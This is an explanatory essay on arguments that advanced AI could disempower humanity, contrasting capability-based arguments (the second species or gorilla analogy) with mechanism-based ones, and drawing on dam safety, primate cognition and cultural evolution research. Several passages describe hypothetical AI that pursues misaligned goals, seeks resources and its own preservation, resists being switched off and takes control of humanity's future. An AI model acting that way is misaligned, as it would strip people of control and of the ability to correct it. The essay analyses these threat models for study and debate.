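# Does greater capability alone make an AI system dangerous? Arguments from capability and arguments from mechanism

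## What is the difference between arguing from capability and arguing from a mechanism?

People who hold that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could endanger humanity give two kinds of reason. In a capability-based argument, the danger follows from what the systems would be able to do. If machines surpass humans in the abilities humans use to run the world, humans may stop running it. A mechanism-based argument describes how the way people build or use a system would lead to harm. The most commonly described path involves a system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The two kinds of argument require different evidence and face different objections. For example, showing that AI systems will have no goals of their own would weaken many mechanism-based arguments but might not affect the capability-based ones.

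Both kinds of argument use terms that people often treat as interchangeable in everyday speech, including capability and power. Capability is what a system could do if someone set it to the task or if it were inclined to do it, regardless of its actual inclinations. Power is the actual ability to change the world, which depends on capability but also on resources, legal rights, allies and position. A system can therefore have a lot of one and little of the other. A chess program that beats every grandmaster has no power over any of them, while a mediocre program that approves or refuses loans has considerable power over the applicants.

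A system is more goal-directed the more steadily it works towards one outcome as circumstances change. A thermostat is slightly goal-directed, and a program that gets a parcel delivered despite a closed road, a missing van and a wrong address is more so. Misalignment is a difference between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend, so the word only applies to systems that pursue something. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which lists misalignment as one of several possible sources of lost control, along with self-replication, deception and power-seeking behaviour.

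Disempowerment means that humans lose effective control over their collective future, whether or not they go extinct. It could happen suddenly or slowly. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, traces the sudden version to the field's early literature, in which a sufficiently capable system either stays under human control or does not. It notes that more recent work describes human influence over social systems gradually declining without any AI making a coordinated bid for power. "Loss of control" is a somewhat narrower term. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses it to mean that AI systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. This definition comes from the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua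 Bengio.

*List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk*, compiled in 2024 by Katja Grace, Nathan Young and Josh Hart for the research group AI Impacts, collects reasons to think that AI progress may cause human extinction or drastically limit human influence over the long-run future. That wording can serve as a definition of existential risk. Under it, permanent disempowerment is an existential catastrophe even if everybody survives.

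### A dam above a town

A dam above a town is a hazard because of the water it holds, while a crack in its wall is one way it could fail. Dam engineers record the hazard and the ways of failing in separate documents, and the same distinction works fairly well for AI. An argument from capability describes how much harm a system could do, and an argument from mechanism describes how that harm could come about.

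Regulators in the United States give each dam a hazard rating based only on the consequences of failure. A "high" rating generally means that people would die if the dam failed. Hawaii DLNR's *Hazard Potential*, a page from the state's land and natural resources department, states that the rating does not reflect the dam's present condition or the likelihood of failure. A high-hazard dam therefore keeps its rating even if its wall is flawless. ASDSO's *Roadmap to Reducing Dam Safety Risks*, from the association of state dam safety officials, lists about 16,745 high-hazard dams in 2025, with 2,522 of them, roughly 15 per cent, in poor or unsatisfactory condition.

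The number of high-hazard dams has grown. FEMA's *dam safety progress report 2012 2013* (2020) put it at 14,726 in 2013. ASDSO attributes the growth to construction downstream, not to new high-hazard dams. So a dam can become more hazardous without being altered if a suburb spreads into the valley below. Similarly, the harm that an AI system of fixed capability could do depends on how much people have come to rely on it.

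*Identifying, Describing, and Classifying Potential Failure Modes* (Blackett, 2020), a training course for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, defines a potential failure mode as a specific chain of events leading to a dam failure. The engineer has to state what starts the chain, how it progresses, and what it does to the structure. "Piping from the embankment into the foundation" is too vague. In Blackett's corrected version, the reservoir rises above 5,634 feet, and water begins to erode the dam's core into open gravel at a badly treated stretch of foundation. The erosion works back upstream until it opens a pipe to the reservoir, and the pipe widens until the crest of the dam collapses.

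Writing out a chain like that does not make it likely. Blackett has engineers complete every chain, even one they think is physically impossible, and only then screen it for credibility. In one of his examples, a great storm arrives while the spillway gates are frozen shut, and the reservoir flows over the top of the dam. Each step follows from the one before, but the weather records contain no case of hard frost at the dam during such heavy rain higher up the basin, so the team drops the scenario. A mechanism-based argument about AI can fail in the same way if it spells out every step but one of them is false.

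The hazard rating and the failure analysis are also linked. Every dam in FERC's inventory with a high or significant hazard rating has a failure-mode analysis, so in practice the potential harm determines which dams engineers examine for ways they could fail.

The comparison is loose in one respect, because a hazard rating says only that people will die if the dam fails. Some capability-based arguments about AI go further and conclude that the more capable party *will* end up in control. An engineer who predicted a flood from the reservoir's volume would likewise be claiming more than the rating does, and would need to justify the prediction.

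### One AI argument of each kind

The best-known capability-based argument is the second species argument. Its premises are that humans dominate other animals because of superior cognitive and coordinating abilities, and that AI will in effect be a new "species" with abilities superior to those of humans. Its conclusion is that AI will dominate humans. Neither premise describes what goals the AI would have or what it would do first.

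The argument from competent non-aligned agents includes a mechanism. According to this argument, people will build systems that pursue goals autonomously, and nobody will work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare. Developers will build or select the systems for competence, which will give the systems the power to achieve their goals. The systems will then steer the future at human expense. Someone who doubts the conclusion can go through these claims and say which one is wrong.

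### Sorting ten arguments

Both arguments come from the list that AI Impacts compiled, which has ten entries. The compilers did not divide them by kind. They also warn, in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, a blog snapshot of the list, that the entries are often not independent, and that some of them approach the same causal pathway through different concepts. Asking of each entry whether its premises describe how the harm would happen gives this division:

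| Argument | Leans on | The step that carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Second species | Capability | Superior abilities gave humans dominance and would give it to AI |
| Large impacts | Capability | AI will change a great deal, and large changes raise the chance of large risks |
| Competent non-aligned agents | Mechanism | Autonomous systems pursue goals at odds with human welfare |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Mechanism | AI sharpens competition, and competition produces outcomes nobody wanted |
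| Loss of control via speed | Mechanism | Events move too fast for people to make meaningful choices |
| Human non-alignment | Mechanism | AI lets some people bring about a future that others find catastrophic |
| Catastrophic tools | Mechanism | AI speeds up and spreads other dangerous technologies |
| Loss of control via inferiority | Both | AI decides better than people do, so people hand it the decisions |
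| Powerful black boxes | Both | Systems that nobody understands go wrong, and their power sets the scale |
| Expert opinion | Neither | Well-placed people give the catastrophe a noticeable probability |

Several of these placements are debatable. "Large impacts" concerns the size of AI's effects more than the abilities of any system, and it sits on the capability side mainly because it doesn't explain how AI would cause harm. It is also the weakest entry. AI Impacts points out that the continued production of electricity has enormous effects too, and nobody regards electricity companies as an existential risk for that reason. "Powerful black boxes" gives a reason to expect errors without saying which errors. The strength of "Expert opinion" depends on the arguments the experts had in mind.

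"Loss of control via inferiority" combines an argument from capability with an argument from mechanism. It starts from a gap in competence and adds a mechanism in which people allocate most decisions to AI because it makes better ones, and so give it control of the future. In this argument, humanity's position is like that of Henry VI, who was crowned as a child and held official power among far more competent advisers.

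The mechanism rows also cover more than misalignment. In "human non-alignment" and "catastrophic tools", the AI may do exactly what its users ask, and the problem is what they ask for.

The objections that AI Impacts lists beside each argument tend to differ by the kind of argument. The objection to the second species argument concerns the inference itself, since an elephant is far cleverer than a beetle, yet elephants do not obviously rule over beetles. Objections to the argument from competent non-aligned agents concern individual steps, such as the assumption that AI will tend to have goals that are bad for humans. But another objection to that argument is that there are many forms of power, and greater competence may not beat them all. This objection applies because the argument includes a premise about capability, the step from "highly competent" to "gains the power to achieve its goals".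 A label in the table therefore records what an argument mainly relies on, and an argument labelled "mechanism" can still include a claim about superior ability.

Nor do the labels divide people into camps. AI Impacts attaches names to most entries, and the same names recur across the division. The philosopher Nick Bostrom appears under both "second species" and "competent non-aligned agents". Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, appears under "second species", "large impacts" and "loss of control via inferiority"; Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, under "second species", "loss of control via speed" and "human non-alignment". (These attributions are inferences from quotations. Young puts 80 per cent on any one of them being right.)

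The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) combines capability and mechanism in its account of lost control. Some future systems would need abilities well beyond those of systems at the time, which would allow them to undermine human control. Some systems would also have to use those abilities, either because someone designed them to or because technical faults caused unintended behaviour.

### How often people argue each way

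The closest thing to a count is *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), which covers almost every episode from 1 to 493 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast consists of long interviews, with many guests from science and technology. Language models summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, then broke each summary into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and its supporting premises. The models tagged every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value judgement. Two models did each task independently, and a third compared their output and decided the final result.

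The models supplied premises that guests left unstated. For example, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, argued that guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever with zero bugs and keeping it bug-free for a century or more. The models added the premise that nobody has ever maintained such software.

This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, of which 209 concerned existential risk: 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models then grouped the chains on each side by shared causal story. In the largest pessimistic group, with 14 chains from 12 speakers, the danger comes from misaligned goals. AI becomes vastly more capable, pursues aims that conflict with human welfare, seeks resources and its own preservation along the way, and displaces humanity. In a smaller group, with 6 chains from 4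 speakers, the danger comes from the intelligence gap, and no step concerns what the AI is trying to achieve. AI overtakes humans, a vastly more intelligent entity can predict and exploit lesser ones, and humans can neither control it nor negotiate with it.

On these figures, misaligned goals come up more than twice as often as the bare gap, but the ratio depends heavily on how the chains are classified. In another 7 chains, from 6 speakers, AI takes over the dominant role on Earth because humans no longer contribute anything unique, which is similar to the second species argument. If those count as arguments from capability, the total is 13 chains, against 14 for misaligned goals. The counts on the pessimistic side add up to 115, so most of the pessimism belongs to neither group. In 11 chains, for example, technology in general advances faster than human wisdom and oversight.

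Two doctoral students reviewed 200 extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation, which suggests the extraction is reliable. But the paper reports no such human check of the grouping, and the 14 and the 6 depend on the grouping. The speakers are also only the people one podcaster chose to interview.

The study has stronger evidence on where the two sides disagree. Koçak and colleagues paired optimistic with pessimistic chains on existential risk and looked for root disagreements, meaning those that would remain if the pair settled everything else. Causal claims made up 40 per cent of the roots but only 29 per cent of the premises, while claims of current fact made up 19 per cent of the roots and 39 per cent of the premises. In 6 chains from 5 speakers, optimists answer the argument from goals by saying that natural selection gave humans the drive to dominate and that designed machines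 have no such drive. In 3 chains from 3 speakers, optimists answer the argument from the gap by saying that a system can be highly intelligent and remain under control. One speaker found the gap itself reassuring, reasoning that beings of astronomically different capability have nothing to fight over.

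## How does the comparison with gorillas and chimpanzees run?

In this comparison, humans are to future machines roughly what gorillas and chimpanzees are to humans today. Versions range from two lines to a report of about 15,000 words, and the longer ones include more about what the machines would be trying to do.

### The texts, from 1951 to 2019

In the earliest of these texts, the 1951 radio talk *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Alan Turing supposes that thinking machines are possible and considers what would follow, without mentioning apes. He expected the machines to surpass human abilities before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He therefore concluded that people should expect the machines "to take control" at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon*.

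That "therefore" rests on the machines' ability, lifespan and communication. Earlier in the talk, Turing had given his machine something like motives, through a pleasure key and a pain key that a schoolmaster would press to train it, but he doesn't use them in the prediction. The passage may also be partly a tease, since *Irony with a Point*, a scholarly article on Turing's intelligent machines, notes that he had in mind intellectuals who feared for their jobs.

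In the talk *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (2015), Nick Bostrom compared Kanzi, an ape who had mastered 200 symbols for words, with the physicist Edward Witten. Bostrom argued that their brains must be much alike, because only about 250,000 generations separate them from a common ancestor and complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve. Fairly minor changes therefore led from using broken-off branches to building intercontinental missiles, and a further change in what does the thinking could have enormous consequences too. A chimpanzee is about twice as strong, pound for pound, as a fit man, yet the fate of chimpanzees depends more on what humans do than on what chimpanzees do. Similarly, once there is superintelligence, meaning machine intelligence far beyond the human level, humanity's fate may depend on what it does.

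This leaves open whether the fate would be bad. Bostrom next discussed what a superintelligence would prefer, and there he dropped the comparison with apes and talked about badly specified goals. In his example, a system with the goal of making people smile takes over the world and sticks electrodes into their facial muscles.

Bostrom also uses the comparison to explain why people might fail to switch the machine off. He said that chimpanzees and Neanderthals had reasons to switch humanity off but did not manage it, because humans are an intelligent adversary who can anticipate threats and plan around them. But a machine able to outwit anyone who reaches for the switch is an obstacle only if it has some reason to stop them, and the comparison with apes doesn't supply that reason. Bostrom's other answer is that people may by then depend on the system too heavily to turn it off, as they do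 on the internet, which could be true even if the system had no reason to resist.

The name "gorilla problem" comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. Russell (2017), in *3 principles for creating safer AI*, showed his audience a picture of gorillas meeting to discuss whether their ancestors should have produced humans, and concluding that it had been a terrible idea. Taken alone, the comparison suggests no remedy except to stop working on AI, which Russell rejected because of AI's benefits. He traced the problem to a mechanism in which a machine has an objective that differs from what people want and defends itself against interference, because it can't achieve the objective if someone switches it off.

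*Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book, dates the split between the gorilla and human lineages to around ten million years ago. Transpolitica's *The Control Problem* quotes the passage, which says that gorillas have essentially no future beyond what humans allow. The passage defines the gorilla problem as whether humans can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" in a world with substantially more intelligent machines. Russell framed this as a question, so a person can take it seriously without predicting the answer.

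### The argument in premises

The shortest version is in Carlsmith's *Gentleness and the artificial other* (2024). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. Its only premise is that AGIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans, and its conclusion is "That's scary." Carlsmith calls this "very far from airtight logic" and uses it to prompt an intuition when he has room for only two sentences.

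The comparison is appealing partly because it spells out so little. Its premise describes the machines as more *powerful*, which assumes that superior ability turns into actual control. Its conclusion is a reaction, which someone could share while thinking a takeover unlikely.

The second species argument does make a forecast, and AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets it out in more detail ("x-risk" is short for existential risk):

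1. When humans and other animals want the same land, humans tend to get their way.
2. The reason is that humans are more cognitively capable.
3. If another "species" appears with superior cognitive abilities, humans will no longer control the future, and most of its value will be lost.
4. AI will take over from humans as the "species" with the greatest cognitive abilities.

The third step combines two claims, that humans would lose control and that most of the future's value would be lost. The history of other animals gives some support to the first claim. The second depends on what the new species would do once it had control, which none of the premises covers. If a superintelligence ran the world much as people would have wished, humans would still have lost control, but it's hard to see why most of the future's value would be lost too.

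The term "cognitive abilities" also needs narrowing. AI Impacts points out that a calculator is better at arithmetic than any human but does not dominate anyone. The opposite error is to require superiority in every ability. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is meaningless because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replied, in a passage quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, but that this does them little good.

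*AGI safety from first principles* (Ngo, 2020) offers a better way to choose the abilities. It argues that human intelligence lets people coordinate complex societies and deploy advanced technology, and so control the world more than any other species does. AIs will eventually surpass people at the kinds of task people use to maintain and exert that control. If the AIs don't want to obey, humanity may become the second most powerful "species" and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. A calculator doesn't surpass people at the tasks that sustain this control, though a machine with a poor memory for digits might.

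Even this short statement has a condition about motives, in "if they don't want to obey". Ngo thought that it relied on several vague concepts and expanded it into four claims. He defends a significant chance that all of them will come true unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it:

1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
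3. Those goals will be misaligned with human goals.
4. The development of such AIs would lead to their gaining control of humanity's future.

The comparison with apes bears on the claims about intelligence and control. Ngo's claims about autonomous goals and misalignment turn the capability-based argument into a mechanism-based one, and he gives separate reasons for each. He expects AIs to pursue large-scale goals because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour and some of the resulting goals will grow in scope. He expects misalignment because human desires are complex and developers' tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate. The claim about control also depends on conditions that have no parallel in the ape case, such as how fast AI develops, how transparent the systems are, and how well people cooperate politically.

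In his conclusion, Ngo ranks the claims by his confidence in them, assuming for each that the earlier ones hold. He is most confident about superior intelligence, then control, then misalignment, and least confident about autonomous goals. The bare comparison omits the last two. Omitting them doesn't strengthen the argument, because its condition "if they don't want to obey" still has to come true, and the comparison gives no reason to expect that.

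In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, adds that two species will come into conflict if both want something that only one can have, such as being the dominant species. On this account, a machine could cause harm without any mistake in its design, but it would still have to want dominance.

### Three uses of the comparison

People can use the comparison as a causal generalisation, an analogy or a proof of possibility, and these uses need very different amounts of evidence.

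As a causal generalisation, the comparison says that superior cognition brings control, as it did for humans and would for AI. This depends on what caused human dominance, and Bostrom's own figures suggest that intelligence wasn't enough. If the Earth were a year old, he says, the human species would be ten minutes old and the industrial era would have started two seconds ago. So humans lived without industry for more than 99 per cent of their existence. Their brains may have been necessary for building missiles, but they also needed something else, and accumulated culture is an obvious candidate. Another is what Ngo calls a "relentless drive to survive and thrive", without which he thinks humans wouldn't have got anywhere. If he is right, human history supports a prediction of control only for machines that have a comparable drive as well as the intelligence.

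The analogy depends on AI resembling humans in enough of the respects that mattered, rather than on a general rule, and each important difference weakens it. It supports something closer to concern than to a forecast. Ngo borrows an illustration from Russell, in which a message from space announces that aliens will land sometime in the next century. Even if people doubt the message and doubt that the aliens are hostile, they should still expect a landing to be a huge event and work hard to make it go well. Ngo warns against stretching this reasoning to very small probabilities. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were much less than 1 per cent, he thinks, the concepts and arguments would probably contain some fundamental confusion that people should clear up before starting practical safety work.

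One lineage of apes came to decide the fate of others that were physically stronger, and on Bostrom's account this took only modest changes to the brain. This one case is enough to show that greater strength doesn't guarantee a species control over its own future. Because it has already happened, that conclusion holds however much AI differs from early humans, but a single case doesn't show how likely such an outcome is.

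The gorilla case is also an imperfect precedent for a *reversal* of control, because gorillas never ruled over humans. They didn't create humans either. The two lineages split from shared ancestors, and much later one acquired power over the other. Turing and Russell have in mind a dominant species that builds its own successor, and the history of the apes contains no example of that.

### Differences of origin

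Russell writes in his book that the gorilla's ancestors created the human line "accidentally, to be sure", and that accident matters a great deal to the comparison with AI. A 2024 commentary in the Taipei Times contrasts the pure chance that produced humans with the deliberate development of AI. Gorillas had no control over early humans or their traits, whereas AI developers choose the training data, test each system before release, retrain it if they dislike the results, and own or rent the machines it runs on.

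Turing had imagined some of this. His talk includes a mechanic who can return a faulty machine to an earlier state so that its schoolmaster can repeat the lesson. Russell's own research programme depends on the same advantage, which gorillas never had. He wants to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain about what those preferences are. Such a machine would have a reason to let people switch it off, since their reaching for the switch would be evidence that it was doing something wrong.

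The fact that humans build AI systems is probably the strongest reply to the analogy, but it is weaker than it looks because developers can build a system without specifying what it will do. Bostrom contrasts older AI, in which programmers entered knowledge by hand, with machine learning, in which the system learns from data. Ngo argues that developers should think of a training objective as a tool for shaping a system's motivations, not as a specification of the goals they want it to have. On this view, a developer has far more influence over an AI than any gorilla had over a human, but less than an engineer has over a bridge.

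The off switch has practical limits as well. Transpolitica points out that large software systems run on many computers with many power supplies. Cutting all the power they use would also stop transport, food production and healthcare, so people would resist doing it.

Other differences in origin make AI look more worrying than early humans. In Daniel Filan's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, a 2022 interview, Ngo notes that a trained model is very cheap to copy. He expects the copies to be aligned if the first system is, and misaligned if it isn't. A developer's mistake would therefore carry over to every copy.

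AI could also run fast. Ngo asks what 10,000 of the best scientists and technologists could achieve if they and their computers ran 1,000 times faster. They would get through 500 years of work in six months. He grants that they would find it much harder to deal with the outside world, and growing a plant for an experiment would seem to them to take centuries. Bostrom compares components. A neuron fires perhaps 200 times a second, while a transistor switches billions of times a second. The ratio is in the millions, but it is a poor guide to how fast a machine would think, since nobody knows how many transistor operations equal one useful step of thought.

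Humans also have advance warning, which gorillas lacked, but Ngo doubts that people would react in time without preparation. He says the world took decades to start treating global warming seriously, and even the coronavirus took months or years to change people's thinking. He finds it plausible that the last stage of progress towards AGI will take less time than governments need to notice and act.

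People have most influence over a system while they are training and testing it, whereas the advantages of copying and speed come once it is in use. The differences of origin make the gorilla's fate a poor guide to humanity's if training goes well, but they could leave people with less time to respond than the other apes had if it goes badly.

### A mother and her baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, expresses the causal generalisation by asking how many examples there are of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he said that there were very few, and that about the only one he knew was a baby controlling its mother. He added that it had taken a lot of evolution to make that possible. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he drew on this exception to propose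 building AI with something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after it became more intelligent than they are.

Why the exception works matters more than how rare it is. A baby has no strength and nothing to bargain with, but gets its way because its mother is disposed to care about it. In Hinton's own example, then, the more capable party's motives determine the outcome. This counts against any rule that more intelligent beings harm less intelligent ones regardless of their motives. It also makes the danger from AI depend on whether developers can produce the right motives, the question Ngo's claim about misalignment addresses.

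However, a baby has only limited control over its mother. It can get her out of bed at night, but she decides where they live. Humanity in that position would be safe and comfortable for as long as the machines cared about it, but it would still be disempowered.

### Humans in the service of ants

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, a chapter for a 2026 volume on the ethics of AI, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer reverses the usual comparison. He supposes that ants had managed to align humans with the ants' interests, and asks what success would look like by the ants' own concepts. He answers with seven short memoirs by humans who serve ants.

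In the opening memoir, the humans build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters. They never develop a theory of disease, so when an infection strikes they can only watch the colonies collapse. Conitzer then varies what the ants allow the humans to do. Humans who are free to act and enjoy killing anteaters set up vast anteater farms and release the animals beside the colonies in order to kill them. Humans who may only give information can't explain infection to an ant. Others may take only actions that ants would recognise, which rules out an antifungal treatment.

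In one of the last two memoirs, humans fill other planets with laboratories to protect the ants, whose hills they treat as sacred and never alter. In the other, a council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand, and decides that some would like to travel at close to the speed of light.

Only the anteater farms resemble the usual story of a badly chosen goal. In several of the other cases, the humans do what the ants arranged, but the ants die anyway because their concepts are too limited to ask for the right help. In the council's case, the humans serve the ants devotedly and make every important decision for them. So a large enough gap in understanding could leave the weaker party without meaningful control even if it had solved the problem of giving the stronger party the right motives. This is an argument from capability, but its conclusion is narrower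 than that of the second species argument. It shows how hard it would be to direct a vastly superior intelligence, but gives no reason to expect one to seize power.

Conitzer concedes that the analogy is "very much broken" in one respect, since ants and humans both evolved, while AI is a human creation. He replies that he is asking what the arrangement would be like, not how it could come about. That reply is fair for his purpose, but someone using gorillas to predict a takeover couldn't rely on it, because how the more capable party arises affects whether it takes control.

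The size of the gap matters too. Conitzer considers the possibility that AI will understand each subject only about as well as a gifted person could after a lifetime of study. People could then still contribute usefully to decisions, and the ants would be a poor comparison. He doubts that AI will stop there, but he finds it more realistic to worry about a system that is vastly superior in some respects and inferior in others. It might, for example, rapidly deploy an organism that kills everyone, even though it couldn't keep itself running for more than a year. Such a system could end human control of the future without becoming a second dominant species.

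## What gave humans power over other apes, and how did the apes come to harm?

The second species argument attributes human dominance to superior cognitive ability. That could mean that one human is much cleverer than one ape, or that humans together know and can do much more than apes together. If individual intelligence gave humans control, a machine that out-thinks a person already has the main thing it needs to gain control. But if control came from a huge stock of shared knowledge and the institutions that use it, a clever machine would need access to those as well.

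A second matter is why the apes suffered. Power over gorillas doesn't explain what humans did with it.

### Children and apes on the same tests

Human brains are roughly three times as large as those of other great apes. The general intelligence hypothesis is that the extra tissue makes humans better at every kind of thinking. The cultural intelligence hypothesis is that humans mainly have special skills for learning from and communicating with each other, and acquire most of their other abilities that way. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) compared the two hypotheses in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*. The first predicts that young children should beat apes by a similar margin at everything, while the second predicts that there should be an age before schooling at which children are no better than apes with objects but already much better with people.

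The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries, 32 orangutans at an Indonesian care centre and 105 German children aged two and a half. Each participant spent three to five hours on them over several days. Some tasks were physical and dealt with space, quantities and causes. Others were social and dealt with learning by observation, communication, and working out what another person sees or intends. The table gives the percentage of correct responses overall and on some of the tasks.

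| Test | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Comparing quantities after an addition | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a hidden reward by its noise | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
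| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The averages fit the cultural hypothesis well, but the individual tasks fit it less well. Children did better than both apes on three of the four causal tasks. Herrmann and colleagues therefore accept that the distinctively human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. The social average also depends heavily on the demonstration task, which had only three trials but counts for a third of the score. Without it, the gap between children and chimpanzees falls from 38 points to 20, which is still large.

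People designed and ran all the tests, which may have favoured the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that in earlier studies using the same social tasks, replacing the human partner with one of the ape's own species had no significant effect. The apes also approached new objects and people more boldly than the children did.

A harder problem is that the children were all the same age, two and a half. Human adults far surpass apes at physical reasoning, and the cultural hypothesis attributes this to what they learn from others as they grow up. But a brain that matures late could also produce the same scores at that age. The battery may also be too insensitive to detect real differences. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer, 2012) reports that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on it as the apes. Equal scores on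 the physical tasks are therefore weak evidence that toddlers and chimpanzees have equal physical intelligence. The evidence on demonstrations is better, because a difference of 86 per cent to 10 is hard to attribute to an insensitive test.

### A chimpanzee's memory for numbers

In his reply to Kevin Kelly, Russell assumed that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans. The best-known evidence comes from Inoue and Matsuzawa's *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007). They taught three chimpanzee mothers and their three offspring to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. In a later test, five numerals appeared briefly in scattered positions before white squares covered them, and the animal had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they hid. Guessing would succeed, on average, once in 120 attempts.

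Inoue and Matsuzawa compared the best-performing mother, Ai, and the best-performing young chimpanzee, her son Ayumu, with nine university students. The numerals stayed visible for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds, the last of which is too short for moving one's eyes around the screen. Ai and the students did worse as the time shortened, and Ai scored below the students' average. Ayumu's accuracy hardly changed, and none of the students came close to the roughly 79 per cent he scored at 210 milliseconds.

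Ayumu had practised a great deal before he was compared with students who hadn't practised at all. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans*, Silberberg and Kearns (2009) reported that two people matched his accuracy after practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two students who beat him. In a 2010 letter to *Science*, quoted by Collins in *Humans 1, Chimps 0*, Cook and Wilson complained that people were still uncritically repeating the claim that chimpanzees have superior memory. Collins now withdraws a post he wrote in 2012 based on Ayumu's performance. He also cites a 2022 review in which Dwight Read and two co-authors put chimpanzee working memory at about the level of a four- or five-year-old child.

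Two trained people per study is a small sample, but it's enough to show that humans can reach Ayumu's score. Russell's broader point doesn't depend on the example, since chimpanzees gain no power from the tasks where they do beat humans, such as the one with the stick.

The memory studies show that adult humans are better than chimpanzees at holding things in mind. This rules out one easy argument for the cultural account, that chimpanzees are individually as clever as people and lack only a culture. It leaves open how much of human power that sort of advantage explains.

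### How know-how builds up

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) describes how a group can come to possess skills that none of its members could have invented alone. Suppose a group makes fishing nets. Learners look for the best net-maker and try to copy her. Most end up somewhat worse than she is, because they misremember a step or never see why it matters. A few do better, through luck or because they tried something new. When the next learners copy the best of those few, the group keeps the improvement after its inventor dies, and later learners can build on it.

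For skill to grow this way, the best of the learners has to surpass the person they all copied. That is more likely with more learners, just as the tallest person in a city is usually taller than the tallest in a village. Henrich's equation for the average change in skill from one generation to the next is

change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

α is the typical loss in copying, which is larger for skills that are hard to learn. β is the spread of results among learners, and N is the number of people who learn from one another. Skill grows if the second term is larger than the first and declines if it is smaller. If the typical loss is five times the spread, a group needs about 83 learners to maintain the skill. If the loss is seven times the spread, it needs about 616. So a small group can maintain simple skills indefinitely while it gradually loses difficult ones. Because of the logarithm,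 each doubling of the group adds the same amount, so each extra person helps less than the one before.

The equation has no term for intelligence, but intelligence could affect the terms it has. Better learners would lose less in copying, and more inventive learners would produce a wider spread of results. Chimpanzees do pass some habits on to each other. But if they copy as poorly as they did in Herrmann's demonstration task, α will be large for almost anything complicated, and most of what one animal discovers will be lost when it dies.

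Henrich later made the wider case in a book, *The Secret of Our Success* (2015). A participant in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, an online discussion of whether the ape comparison applies to AI, summarises some of the book's evidence: European explorers stranded in unfamiliar country often died unless they could learn from the local people. The explorers had ordinary human brains, but they didn't know which plants were safe or how to prepare them.

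### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built his equation to explain why Tasmanians had so few kinds of tools. People walked to Tasmania from Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, isolating their descendants. When Europeans arrived in the eighteenth century, the Tasmanians had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians 200 kilometres to the north had almost all of those and hundreds more, including spear-throwers, nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

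Part of the difference appears to come from technology the Tasmanians lost. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and 15 for every bone tool 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, the bone tools had vanished. Henrich thinks that people had used some of them to make fitted clothing, which the later Tasmanians also lacked despite the cool climate. Fish bones disappear from the record around 3,800 years ago, although one archaeologist suspects that they came from the stomachs of butchered seals, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished. On Henrich's account, the Tasmanians gradually lost the more difficult skills over hundreds of generations because they had fewer people to learn from, not because their minds had changed.

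If he is right, this is one of the clearest separations of intelligence from technology in history. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues disagree in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). They point out that learners in his model always copy the most skilled person available, whereas field studies of small-scale societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents. In simulations where everyone copies a same-sex parent, or whatever most people do, a larger population brings no gain in skill. They also doubt that a group whose skills slipped would switch to simpler tools. A village whose nets now catch 90 fish a day instead of 100 might keep using them, practise more, or eat something else.

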